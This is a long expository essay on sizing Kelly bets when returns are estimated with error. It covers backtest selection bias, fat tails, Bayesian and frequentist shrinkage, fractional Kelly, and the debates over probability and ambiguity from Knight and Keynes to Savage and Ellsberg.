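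The 3,000 months are a calculated figure that depends heavily on its assumptions. If only the means are estimated with error, the number of months needed is the number of assets divided by the difference between the squared Sharpe ratios of the best portfolio and the equal-weight portfolio. For 25 assets, DeMiguel and colleagues assumed monthly ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, which gives 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months. Ratios of 0.15 and 0.08 give about 1,600 months, and ratios of 0.40 and 0.20 give just over 200.

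Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, use a different formula and get almost the same figure, 3,205 months for 25 assets. They also give another reason why equal weights are hard to beat. If a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away, the equal-weight portfolio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows. The simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues use a market of this kind. With 50 assets, equal weights had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1466 and the best portfolio 0.1477, and the standard method needed 158,043 months to beat equal weights. For a Kelly investor, the difference between the two portfolios was about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. This small potential gain explains the number of months needed as much as the poor estimates do. Yuan and Zhou find that combining equal weights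 with an estimated portfolio can beat equal weights alone when the number of assets is small relative to the length of the record.

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, object that the original comparison was designed around portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. In their tests, standard optimisation often beat equal weights before trading costs, although the costs could cancel the advantage. They also propose two methods that trade less, and report that both beat equal weights even when costs are high. One of them, volatility timing, moves money towards assets with a lower estimated variance. Variance is the quantity that past returns reveal best, so the method's success is compatible with Merton's argument.

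Equal weighting settles how an investor divides money among risky assets, but not how much she keeps in cash. The calculation behind the 3,000 months assumes that the equal-weight investor already holds the right total amount of risky assets. In practice, she must still estimate the mean return on the equal mix, and the estimation error causes the same loss of 1/(2T) as for any single asset. When DeMiguel and colleagues let investors hold cash as well, equal weighting fell from second place to ninth on a risk-adjusted measure of returns, although no other method beat it consistently.

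### Choosing the best of many backtests

The disagreement may partly reflect which datasets researchers choose, a problem Bowei Li calls sample selection bias. Li tested optimising rules across many datasets and found that they beat equal weights by a statistically significant margin in no more than 10% of the datasets. Overall, most of the rules did significantly worse than equal weights.

The same bias affects an investor who searches for a good strategy. A backtest estimates how a rule would have performed on past data. Suppose she backtests ten independent rules on 25 years of data, and none has any real value. Each estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, and the best of the ten will average about 0.31 through luck alone, which is the Sharpe ratio of the running example. The best of 100 worthless rules will average 0.50, and the best of 1,000 will average 0.65. If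 she found the running example this way and holds the apparent Kelly bet of 1.5, her wealth will grow 4.5 percentage points a year more slowly than cash.

The 1/(2T) formula does not include this loss, because it assumes that she chose the asset before looking at its returns. Sampling the same years more often does not help, for the reason Merton gave. A longer record reduces the role of luck, unless she also tries many more rules. If the record doubles in length and she squares the number of rules she tries, she can get roughly the same false Sharpe ratio.

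Jiayu Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, sets a rough limit on how many strategies an investor should test in searching for a good one. The logarithm of that number should be at most half the squared Sharpe ratio of the best attainable strategy, multiplied by the number of independent observations. With a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 and 25 years of data, the limit is about three strategies. Researchers have also proposed that a new strategy's mean return should be at least three standard errors above zero. The mean in the running example is only 1.5 standard errors above zero, and would have to stay at 6% for 100 years to pass. Investors often keep some data aside for a final test, but this protects them only once, because if they look at the result, change the rule and test again, the reserved data become part of the search.

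### Fat tails and missing disasters

Kan and Zhou's formulas assume that returns follow a bell curve, but real returns have fat tails, with more extreme gains and losses than a bell curve implies. Kan and Lassance (2024) show in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Fat Tails and Parameter Uncertainty* that fat tails make estimated portfolios perform worse. In their example with five assets, 120 months of data and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3, fat tails raise the expected loss from 2.3% to 2.8% a month. They also recalculated the best holdings for six sets of share returns, again with 120 months of data. Allowing for fat tails reduced the holding of the estimated best portfolio by 24% on average, and that of the estimated lowest-variance portfolio by 49%.

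An earlier study found that ignoring fat tails costs investors little. Kan and Lassance attribute this finding to the study's long record, small number of assets and limits on portfolio weights. For a single asset with 300 monthly returns, their approximation implies that even quite fat tails add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to the loss from estimation error. Fat tails are more dangerous to an investor who holds one asset when the extreme loss has not yet happened.

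A disaster with a 2% chance each year is missing from 60% of 25-year records. Suppose the asset in the running example faces such a disaster, a sudden fall of 70%, on top of its ordinary fluctuations. A record without the fall will still give an estimated mean of about 6% and a volatility of about 20%, although the true mean is 4.6%. The true Kelly bet is about 0.76, half the apparent bet of about 1.5. An investor with an exposure of 1.5 would lose everything in the fall and still owe money. If the record included one disaster, the estimated mean would be about 3.2%, which is too low.

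*Leverage and Uncertainty* (2016) makes the same point with a simple model of a rare large loss. The risk of such a loss can go unnoticed in the average growth rate, yet it reduces the right exposure. Knowing the true mean and variance would not fully solve the problem. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers a bet with a 95% chance of gaining 15% and a 5% chance of losing 95% of the stake. Under the usual approximation, which uses only the mean and the average squared return, the best stake is all of the gambler's wealth, but betting that much shrinks wealth by about 1.7% per bet in the long run. The exact Kelly bet is two thirds of wealth, which makes wealth grow by about 4% per bet. After 25 of these bets, a gambler would have a 28% chance of never having seen a loss.

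### A changing process

More years of data improve an estimate only if the old years still apply. Merton found that the volatility of American shares averaged 27.9% a year between 1926 and 1946 and 13.8% between 1946 and 1978. With a mean excess return of 6%, the Kelly bet would have been 0.77 in the first period and 3.15 in the second. An investor can track changes in volatility fairly well from recent daily returns, but not changes in the mean, because a short period contains almost no information about it.

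Suppose that the true mean of the running example drifts up or down at random by about one percentage point a year. The standard error of a 25-year average, as an estimate of today's mean, is then 4.9% instead of 4%. A 100-year average has a larger error, 6.1%, because most of its data are out of date. The best length for a simple average is about 35 years, with an error of 4.8%. Even if the investor gave recent years the ideal amount of extra weight, the error would never fall much below 4.4%, however long the record.

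Jiayu Li instead describes change as a shift in how often markets are in each condition, such as calm growth or financial crisis. A strategy may work the same way each time a condition returns, but it can still fail if the future contains a different mix of conditions. Li measures the possible shift by how many times as often a condition may occur in the future as it did in the past. A value of 4 means a condition that filled 10% of the record could fill 40% of the next decade.

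In the running example, suppose the asset returned an average of 8% above cash in ordinary years, which made up 90% of the record, and 12% below cash in bad years, which made up the other 10%. The overall mean is 6% above cash. If bad years make up 40% of the next 25 years, the mean falls to zero, and so does the Kelly bet, even if the investor had estimated the mean for each kind of year perfectly.

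Li proves that, in this model, past data can show that an assumed limit on the shift is too low but can never show that it is high enough, because the future may contain a condition that the record does not. Li illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every morning until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken was right about ordinary days, but its record did not include the day before Thanksgiving. An investor therefore has to set the limit by judgement, for example by asking whether a currency peg could break or a central bank could change its policy. If she uses the historical average, she assumes that the mix of conditions will stay the same.

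## Shrinking the bet for estimation error

The Kelly bet of 1.5 in the running example depends on an estimated mean of 6% with a standard error of 4%. An investor can allow for this error in a Bayesian or a frequentist way. A Bayesian combines the estimate with what she believed before she saw the returns, and uses the result to size her bet. A frequentist looks for a formula that would produce good bets on average across all the return histories the asset might have generated. The two methods often give different exposures for the same data, and people who confuse them tend to argue about whether uncertainty is a reason to bet less at all.

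### Combining the record with a prior

A prior is the probability distribution an investor gives to an unknown quantity before looking at the data. Suppose she has no reason to expect the asset to beat cash, but thinks its true mean excess return could easily be a few percentage points above or below zero. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4% would describe this belief.

The 25 returns then change her belief according to Bayes' theorem. If the prior and the estimation error both follow bell curves, the mean of the new distribution, called the posterior mean, is a weighted average. With t for the spread of the prior and e for the standard error of the estimate,

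posterior mean = (prior mean/t² + estimate/e²) / (1/t² + 1/e²)

Here t and e are both 4%, so the prior and the record get equal weight, and the posterior mean is 3%, halfway between 0% and 6%. Dividing that by the variance gives an exposure of 0.75, half the original Kelly bet.

Sid Browne and Ward Whitt worked out the Bayesian version of Kelly's problem in 1996. An investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and trades continuously should set her exposure to the posterior mean divided by the variance, and update it as new returns arrive. The remaining uncertainty about the mean, which has a standard deviation of 2.8% in the running example, does not affect her exposure.

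With a prior centred on zero, the rule is to hold a fraction t²/(t² + e²) of the estimated Kelly bet. Li derives the same fraction for a researcher who picks strategies from a pool in which the true Sharpe ratios scatter around zero, and calculates how much growth investors lose by ignoring it. If the running example comes from a pool whose true means have a spread of 4%, investors' wealth will on average grow no faster than cash if they hold the full estimated Kelly bet, and one percentage point a year faster than cash if they hold half of it.

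The exposure depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows for an estimate of 6%.

| Centre of the prior | Spread of the prior | Posterior mean | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.30 |
| 0% | 4% | 3.0% | 0.75 |
| 0%, negative means excluded | 4% | 3.8% | 0.94 |
| 4% | 2% | 4.4% | 1.10 |
| 0% | 8% | 4.8% | 1.20 |

The third row rules out negative expected returns for the market, as Merton advised. The fourth might suit someone who has studied other countries' stock markets and expects this one to resemble them. Her prior must be based on something other than the 25 returns, or she will count them twice.

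The record provides little evidence about which prior is right. If the prior is centred on zero, estimates from 25 years of data should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 4.5% if the prior's spread is 2%, and 8.9% if it is 8%. An estimate of 6% would be unremarkable in either case, yet the wider prior leads to four times the exposure.

### Choosing a factor before seeing the data

The frequentist procedure needs no prior. It holds the true mean m fixed and considers all the estimates m̂ that 25 years of returns might have produced. The investor decides in advance to hold a fraction k of whatever Kelly bet the data suggest, so her exposure will be k × m̂/s², where s is the volatility. From the growth formula for known odds, her extra growth will be

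(k × m × m̂ − k² × m̂²/2)/s²

The average of m̂ over all possible records is m. The average of m̂² is larger than m², because errors in both directions add to it, and equals m² + e². Her expected extra growth is therefore

(k × m² − k² × (m² + e²)/2)/s²

which is highest when

k = m²/(m² + e²)

If the true mean is 6%, the best factor is 36/(36 + 16) = 0.69, which raises expected growth from 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points a year. Applying this factor to an estimate of 6% gives an exposure of about 1.04.

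*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) solves the equivalent problem for bets that either win or lose. *Fractional Kelly* (Morse) reworks one of its examples, an even-money bet with a true winning probability of 70%. The bettor should stake nearly the full estimated Kelly bet if the standard error of the probability is 5 percentage points, and about half of it if the standard error is 20 points. The formula above gives almost the same answers. The bet gains 40 cents per dollar staked on average, and the standard error of that gain is twice that of the probability, so the factors are 0.94 and 0.5.

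In this framework some shrinkage is always best, although Morse notes that the proof assumes the bettor can take either side of the bet. The assumption makes little difference in the running example, where the best shrinkage factor rises only from 0.69 to 0.71 for an investor who refuses to bet against the asset.

Baker and McHale found that shrunken stakes did better than raw Kelly stakes both in simulations and on a set of tennis bets. The tennis result is more interesting, because in a simulation the researchers choose the size of the error. But part of the improvement on the tennis bets may come from the accuracy of the bookmakers' odds. Morse shows that staking a fraction k of the Kelly bet is the same as staking the full Kelly bet after moving one's own probability towards the one implied by the odds. For example, if a bettor thinks a player has a 60% chance and the odds imply 50%,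 lowering her estimate to 55% halves her Kelly bet from 20% to 10% of her money. If the bookmakers' odds are more accurate than the bettor's model, shrinking will help for that reason alone.

### The problem of estimating the factor

The formula for k contains the true mean, which the investor doesn't know, or she wouldn't need a shrinkage factor. The usual solution is to use the estimated mean instead, which is how the running example gets 0.69 from an estimate of 6%. But k then varies with the record, and it is close to 1 when the record overstates the mean, which is when she most needs to shrink her bet.

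The next table gives the expected extra growth from three rules, averaged over all the 25-year records that each true mean could produce. The second column gives each rule's exposure when the estimate is 6%.

| Rule | Exposure | True mean 0% | True mean 3% | True mean 6% | True mean 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimated Kelly bet | 1.5 | −2.0% | −0.9% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Factor calculated from the estimate | 1.04 | −0.9% | −0.2% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
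| Half the estimated Kelly bet | 0.75 | −0.5% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 7.1% |

When the shrinkage factor is calculated from the data, most of the benefit predicted by the formula disappears, and none remains if the true mean is 6%. Always halving the bet produces more growth than keeping the full bet if the true mean is below about 6.9% (√3 times the standard error), and less if it is above.

No formula can avoid this trade-off for a single asset. The growth lost to a wrong exposure is proportional to the squared error in the mean the investor bets on. Statisticians have proved that, for one bell curve with known volatility, no other estimator does at least as well as the ordinary average at every true mean and better at some. Any rule that shrinks the bet must therefore do worse for some true means. An investor who adopts one is relying on a prior, stated or not, that the true mean is probably small.

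In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein discovered that the ordinary averages lose this protection when there are three or more assets. Rising and Wyner use his idea in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* to explain why fractional Kelly works well in practice. They prove that holding a fraction of the estimated Kelly portfolio is the same as moving every estimated mean the same proportion of the way towards the return on cash, then holding the full Kelly portfolio. A fractional Kelly investor can therefore be seen as a full Kelly investor with better estimates.

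For one asset, their formula for the fraction reduces to 1 − e²/m̂². In the running example, this gives a fraction of 0.56 and an exposure of 0.83. The formula works badly for one asset. If the true mean is 6%, its expected growth is about 2.0 points, less than without shrinkage. With 25 assets, the formula pools the evidence from all of them, so the fraction depends much less on luck.

Rising and Wyner tested this on simulated returns based on S&P 500 shares that had traded continuously from 1999 to 2010. In each of 1,000 trials, they picked 25 shares at random and built two portfolios. One used shrunken means with estimated variances and covariances, and the other used unshrunken means with the true variances and covariances. The first lost far less growth, despite using less accurate variances and covariances. They conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds because it reduces estimation error,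 not because it reduces risk.

This explanation of growth is convincing, since betting less than the Kelly amount can only lower growth when the odds are known. But the formula may not give the best fraction, because it minimises the squared error of the means. This is the same as minimising lost growth for one asset, but not for several correlated ones.

Errors in the volatility estimate are a smaller reason to shrink the bet. *Optimal Betting* (2025) cites a proof by Han, Yu and Mathew that the estimated Kelly portfolio is too large on average when logarithmic returns follow bell curves. Dividing by an estimated variance has this effect even when the estimate is right on average, because underestimating the variance raises the bet by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the running example, the bet is on average about 9% too large with 25 yearly returns and less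 than 1% too large with 300 monthly ones.

### Whether doubt alone is a reason to bet less

Many bettors believe that they should stake less on a 60% chance they are unsure of than on a 60% chance they are certain of. For a single bet and logarithmic utility, this is wrong. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 50% of the time or one that lands heads 70% of the time. The expected logarithm of wealth after staking a fraction f on heads is

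½ × [0.5 log(1 + f) + 0.5 log(1 − f)] + ½ × [0.7 log(1 + f) + 0.3 log(1 − f)]

This adds up to 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f), the same as for a coin known to land heads 60% of the time, so the best stake is 20% in both cases. The expression is linear in the probability of heads, so only the average of that probability matters. The bettor will learn more about the coin from later flips and change her later stakes, but that is no reason to change the first one.

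The same is true of the running example, because the growth formula is also linear in the unknown mean. If the investor's posterior mean is 3%, she should hold 0.75 of her wealth in the risky asset, whether her remaining uncertainty about the mean is 0.5 or 5 percentage points.

The simulations in *Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) come close to this result without assuming it. The bet pays even money and wins about 70% of the time, so the Kelly bet is 40% of wealth. When the program redraws the probability before each bet with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best stake falls to 38%, and with 20 points it falls to 36%. By the argument above, the best stake should stay at 40% as long as the average probability stays at 70%. With the larger spread, the program cuts off probabilities above 100%, which slightly lowers the average. The rest of the difference is probably noise from a limited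 number of runs.

To reconcile this with Baker and McHale's proof that one should always shrink the bet, a Bayesian would say that the proof holds the true probability fixed and evaluates a formula across the estimates a bettor might have received. The bettor, however, has one particular estimate and doesn't know the true probability. If her honest probability is 60% after taking everything into account, it already allows for her doubts, and she should make the Kelly bet for 60%.

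A defender of shrinking can reply that few people's estimates are that well calibrated. If someone makes a long series of bets on different events, always with errors of about the same size, those errors will cost her money, and smaller stakes would have cost her less. A Bayesian would answer that she should then correct her probabilities. If the events she calls 70% likely happen only 60% of the time, she should call them 60% likely and bet accordingly. Morse also sees this tension, and finds Baker and McHale's method neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

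Both sides are right, because they take different averages. Assets with a true mean return of 6% have sample means that average 6%. But if true means scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 4%, assets with a sample mean of 6% have true means that average only 3%. The sample mean is therefore unbiased in the frequentist sense but still too high to bet on. An investor who replaces it with the posterior mean needs no further correction.

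If she examines ten independent assets from this pool and buys the one with the best record, its estimated mean will average about 8.7%, but its true mean will average about 4.4%. According to *Why fractional Kelly?*, Thorp's case for fractional Kelly rests mainly on a habit of overestimating the chances of winning, not on uncertainty as such. In *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, Chu, Wu and Swartz also start by observing that sports bettors often overestimate their chances. In the cases they studied, all of their corrected stakes were smaller than the Kelly bet, but the size of the reduction varied markedly with how they scored errors.

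Betting against better-informed people has a similar effect. Someone who knows nothing about football and gives every team a 50% chance may be right half the time. But if a bookmaker offers her slightly better than even money on a particular team, she should decline, because the offer is evidence that the team's chance of winning is below 50%.

### When half Kelly is right

Half Kelly follows from estimation error only if the prior is centred on zero and its spread equals the standard error of the estimate. With a volatility of 20% and 25 years of data, the standard error is 4%, so this means assuming that true Sharpe ratios typically lie within about 0.2 of zero. If the spread of the prior stays at 4%, the right fraction of full Kelly is 29% after 10 years of data, 50% after 25 and 80% after 100. An investor who stays at half Kelly as the evidence accumulates will end up holding too little.

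Li derives half Kelly by assuming that no strategy in the pool has a yearly Sharpe ratio above some ceiling. The investor should then hold at most 1/(1 + x) of the estimated Kelly bet, where x is the number of parameters she has estimated divided by the product of the years of data and the square of the ceiling. With one parameter, 25 years and a ceiling of 0.2, x equals 1 and the limit is one half. Raising the ceiling to 0.3 raises the limit to 0.69, but estimating ten parameters with that same ceiling lowers it to 0.18. Half Kelly is therefore the limit when x equals 1, meaning that she has estimated as many parameters as the data can support. In this model, betting the full estimate is justified only if estimation has used up almost none of the available evidence.

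Li also warns against correcting for estimation error twice. An investor who lowers her estimate from 6% to 3% and then also applies half Kelly ends up with an exposure of 0.375. Betting too little is safer than betting too much, but the second correction gives up growth for no reason.

A dislike of risk is a separate reason to halve the bet. Harriet, the cautious investor in Samuelson's letters, would hold half the Kelly bet even if she knew the odds. If she also has to estimate the mean, she can justifiably halve it again and hold about 0.375. Half Kelly may be popular largely because it is a round number that suits several such arguments reasonably well.

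All of these calculations require the investor to know how large her errors usually are. The standard error of an average return is easy to calculate if returns come from a stable process, but there is no such formula for a probability based on judgement. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* treats whether to allow for one's own errors as a largely open question, but answers it for a bookmaker in a simple model. Suppose gamblers' opinions of a team's chances are spread evenly over 10 percentage points on either side of the true probability. A bookmaker who knows the true probability should set prices 3.3 points on either side of it. One whose own estimates have a typical error of 2.5 points should widen this to about 4.5 points. This adjustment is simple if he knows his typical error, but he would need a long record of past forecasts to learn it.

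### Doubt about forecasts and low stock holdings

Grant and Johnstone used this kind of caution in *Underbetting the Market* (2025) to explain why people hold so few shares. They took 1,182 months of American returns since 1926 and set apart the 30 worst, about 2.5% of the total. An investor with logarithmic utility who expected the future to resemble this record would hold 221% of her wealth in shares. They then gave the bad months a higher probability than their historical frequency. With a 4.5% chance of a bad month, her best holding fell to 98% of her wealth, and with a 6% chance it fell to 25%. For a much more cautious investor, a 6% chance reduced it to 5%.

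They propose that such fears help explain the equity premium puzzle, which is that shares have beaten safe assets by more than standard models of risk aversion can easily justify. If investors hold back, share prices are lower, and those who do buy earn more when companies deliver their profits.

This sensitivity comes partly from a lower expected return, not from doubt alone. Raising the chance of a bad month from 3% to 6% lowers the average excess return from 0.58% to 0.10% a month, while the variance rises only moderately. At the lower mean, even an investor with no doubts would hold very little. *Why fractional Kelly?* gives a similar example. A share has a 60% chance of rising by a quarter and a 40% chance of falling by a quarter, so the Kelly bet is 0.8. Adding a 1% chance that the share becomes worthless reduces the exact Kelly bet to about 0.49. The added risk worsens the expected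 odds, so a log investor should bet less.

The change is also larger than Grant and Johnstone suggest. If bad months really had a 6% chance and came independently, 1,182 months should have contained about 71 of them, give or take 8, but they contained only 30. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. An investor who assumes 6% must therefore believe that the future will be worse than the past. Nobody can rule that out, but it is a specific forecast rather than general caution about forecasts.

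They also simulate 30 rounds of a bet that the investor believes she has a 60% chance of winning, when her true chance is 52.5%. At the true probability the bet pays no more on average than cash, so overbetting lowers her growth rate. If she stakes the full Kelly bet, her wealth grows at about 3.8% a round, while cash earns 5%. If she stakes 30% of it, her wealth grows at 4.9%. With the full Kelly bet she finishes behind cash 62% of the time, compared with 28% when her belief is correct.

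### Using options against estimation error

Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, try to remove estimation risk without shrinking the bet. In their model, a share either rises by one fixed factor or falls by another in each period. The investor can also trade put options, which pay out when the share ends the period below an agreed price. If she has estimated the model correctly, options make no difference, because with only two outcomes a mix of shares and cash can copy any option.

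Options matter when she misjudges how much the share will move. A portfolio that buys puts gains if the share moves more than she expected, and one that sells puts gains if it moves less. She does not know which mistake she is making, so she puts part of her wealth in each and lets both grow. Over time the better portfolio makes up most of her wealth. Lillo and colleagues prove that the long-run growth rate of the combination equals that of the better portfolio and is never below that of the ordinary Kelly bet. In simulations the combination roughly matched the better portfolio after 300 rounds, but not after five.

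The short horizon is a serious limitation. An investor who starts with half her money in each portfolio can end up with as little as half the wealth she would have had by putting it all in the better one. That shortfall lowers growth by at most 0.2 percentage points per period over 300 periods, but by up to 2.8 points a year over 25 years, which is more than the average loss from estimating the mean in the running example.

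The protection also depends on what the investor has got wrong. The gains arise because the option's price reflects the same mistaken moves that she expects, whereas traders in a real option market might have estimated them better. If she is right about the moves and wrong only about the probability of a rise, shares and cash can still copy the options. Both portfolios then become the ordinary Kelly bet for the wrong probability, so combining them achieves nothing. Such options would therefore not address the main problem in the running example, the poorly estimated mean.

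### Beliefs too uncertain for expected utility

Only an investor with logarithmic utility can ignore remaining doubts about the mean. Suppose Harriet has a posterior mean of 3% with a standard deviation of 2.8%, and must commit to one exposure for 25 years. Her best exposure would be 0.375 if she were certain of the 3%, but with her doubts it is 0.30, because a low true mean would hurt her every year. Tom, the bold investor from the same letters, should instead raise his exposure from 1.5 to 3, because a high true mean would make him extremely rich. If he must commit for 50 years, he has no best exposure, because he would always prefer a larger one.

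The difficulty is worse if investors are also unsure of the volatility. A standard Bayesian calculation then gives the next logarithmic return a Student's t distribution, which has fat tails. The economist John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that expected utility can cease to exist for investors like Tom and Harriet after small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior information.

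Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011) explain why in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty*. Harriet's utility is −1/w, so the harm from a fall in the logarithm of her wealth grows exponentially with the size of the fall. Under a Student's t distribution, the probability of a fall shrinks more slowly than the harm grows, so the worst outcomes, however rare, make her expected utility minus infinity. Over a single period she can avoid this by keeping some cash, which remains even if the asset becomes worthless. But if she rebalances continuously to a fixed exposure, she keeps moving that cash into the falling asset, and no positive exposure is acceptable.

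A Kelly investor is safer because she needs only the average logarithm of her wealth to be finite, a much weaker requirement. But she can still be wiped out if she borrows to invest and cannot trade during a crash. At an exposure of 1.5, a fall of two thirds is enough, and at 1.04, a fall of about 96% is. If she assigns any probability to such a fall before her next chance to trade, the expected logarithm of her wealth is minus infinity, so she must keep her exposure at 1 or below, even if the shrinkage formula recommends more.

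Ñíguez and colleagues restore expected utility by using a distribution whose tails can be fat over the range of ordinary data but eventually thin out as fast as a bell curve's. Other economists have assumed a limited list of possible outcomes or a utility function with a lower bound. These fixes all work mathematically, but investors often cannot tell from the data which of the competing distributions is right. Whether Harriet holds some of the asset or none can therefore depend on the probability she assumes for losses far larger than any in her 25 years of returns.

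## Whether an investor always has a probability to use

A Bayesian investor with a short record of returns uses a prior to make up for the missing data. In the running example, exposures ranged from 0.30 to 1.20 depending on the prior, though the record gave little evidence for choosing one of these priors over another. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether an investor in this position has good grounds for choosing any particular prior. One side holds that some events have no measurable probability, while the other holds that anyone who chooses consistently already acts on definite probabilities, even if unknowingly.

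### Events without a measurable probability

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die. An insurer estimates the chance of a fire by counting how many similar buildings burned in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few similar cases exist, and must rely on judgement. Knight called cases like the manufacturer's "uncertainty" and those that people can measure "risk". A business can treat risk as just another cost, as when a champagne maker who knows what share of his bottles will burst adds the loss to his price.

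Knight thought the boundary was a matter of degree, since any case belongs to some class if similarity is defined loosely enough. The manufacturer could look at how other factory extensions turned out, or at how often his own judgements had been right, and get different answers. An investor has the same difficulty, because she could class the next 25 years of an asset with its last 25, with American shares since 1900, or with every stock market in history, including those that collapsed.

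Knight thought that people can choose without a measured probability. He wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the colours were equally likely. But he also thought that a businessman forms an estimate, judges how far to trust it, and acts on both judgements. The Kelly calculation for a single bet uses the estimate but not how far the investor trusts it.

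John Maynard Keynes went further in the same year, in *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his treatise on probability. For Keynes, a probability is the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, and often the evidence justifies no particular number. Sometimes it does not even justify ranking one probability against another. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and whether to take an umbrella is then an arbitrary choice.

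Keynes argued that an insurer can profit from a price that doesn't measure a probability, so the willingness of insurers at Lloyd's of London to price almost anything doesn't show that a probability is always available. In August 1912, before the American presidential election, Lloyd's quoted 60% of the sum insured for cover against a win by Woodrow Wilson, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. A broker who sold equal cover against all three would collect 110% and pay out 100%, even if the individual quotes were arbitrary.

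### Probabilities inferred from choices

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a critique of Keynes, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed inferring a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), de Finetti held that everyone judges probabilities and acts on them in daily life, and that not even a financier would deny it. He set out the theory at length in *La prévision* (1937).

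The best-known argument that an investor always has a probability to use is the sure-loss, or Dutch book, argument. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if an asset beats cash next year, and another pays $100 if it does not. The investor names a price for each ticket at which she would either buy or sell it. If her prices are $60 and $50, someone can sell her both for $110. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses $10 whatever the asset does. If her prices are $45 and $40, someone can buy both from her for $85 and collect $100, so she loses $15. Only prices that add up to $100 protect her from a sure loss, which means they must behave like probabilities.

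De Finetti's approach also answers Knight's point about unique events. As *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains, he justified probability by the consistency of a person's beliefs, not by repetition. He doubted that even the idea of a repeatable event was clear, since nobody knows all the conditions of an experiment.

The argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the investor will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. If she pays at most $40 for either ticket and sells neither for less than $60, nobody can force a sure loss on her, because she pays at most $80 to buy both and receives at least $120 for selling both. Second, consistency doesn't determine which probability she should use. Prices of $60 and $40 protect her from a sure loss just as well as prices of $10 and $90.

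In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage rebuilt the theory on choices between bets, assuming no prices but assuming that a rational person can rank any two options. Moscati explains in *Ellsberg 1961* (2024) that someone who satisfies Savage's seven postulates behaves as if she were maximising expected utility with one definite set of probabilities. Her probability for an event can be found by comparing a bet on it with a bet whose chance is known. Suppose the investor is indifferent between winning $100 if the asset beats cash next year and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 62 red balls in 100. Her probability that the asset beats cash is 62%, which in the running example corresponds to a mean of 6% and a Kelly bet of 1.5. If she is instead indifferent when the urn has 56 red balls, the mean is 3% and the Kelly bet is 0.75. Few people could say confidently which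 of the two urns matches their beliefs.

### Ellsberg's urn

Under one of Savage's postulates, usually called the sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same amount when a particular event happens, the size of that payment should not affect which bet a person prefers. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people deliberately break this rule.

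An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and the player can choose among four bets.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If they choose the bet they think is more likely to win, the first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Risk aversion cannot explain them either, because the only possible results are $100 and nothing. A rule based only on the best and worst prizes also fails to explain them, because those prizes are the same for all four bets.

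A and D have known chances of winning, while B and C do not. Ellsberg called this lack of information about the chances ambiguity. He suggested that people value a bet by averaging their best estimate of its expected payoff with its lowest possible expected payoff, and that they give the lowest payoff more weight when they trust their estimate less. With equal weights, and a best estimate of one third for each colour, A is worth $33, B $17, C $50 and D $67, which matches the common choices.

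Ellsberg's first subjects were mostly colleagues at seminars. Moscati reports that Paul Samuelson, the critic of the Kelly bet, chose as Savage's theory requires. Savage's own choices violated the theory, and he kept to them after thinking them over. Laboratory experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found that Ellsberg's pattern was frequent and systematic.

Later work found that this aversion to ambiguity is strongest when people bet on gains with a moderate or high chance of winning. In some studies of losses, most people preferred the ambiguous bet. Some evidence also suggests that the aversion disappears when people judge an ambiguous bet without a clearer one to compare it with. This weakens the case for treating these choices as a principle. An investor who dislikes a fund only when she sees it next to a more familiar one is reacting to the comparison rather than to evidence about the fund.

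### Mistakes or reasonable caution

The statistician Harry Roberts attributed the choices to mistakes and misunderstandings. Ellsberg replied that he was concerned with people who understood the conflict with Savage's postulates and kept their choices anyway.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who felt guilty about the same temptation, had a better argument. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet the player gets. Under the first plan she gets A on heads and D on tails, and under the second she gets B on heads and C on tails. If she prefers A to B and D to C, she should prefer the first plan, because it gives her the better bet however the coin lands. But whichever ball is drawn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give her the same 50% chance of $100.

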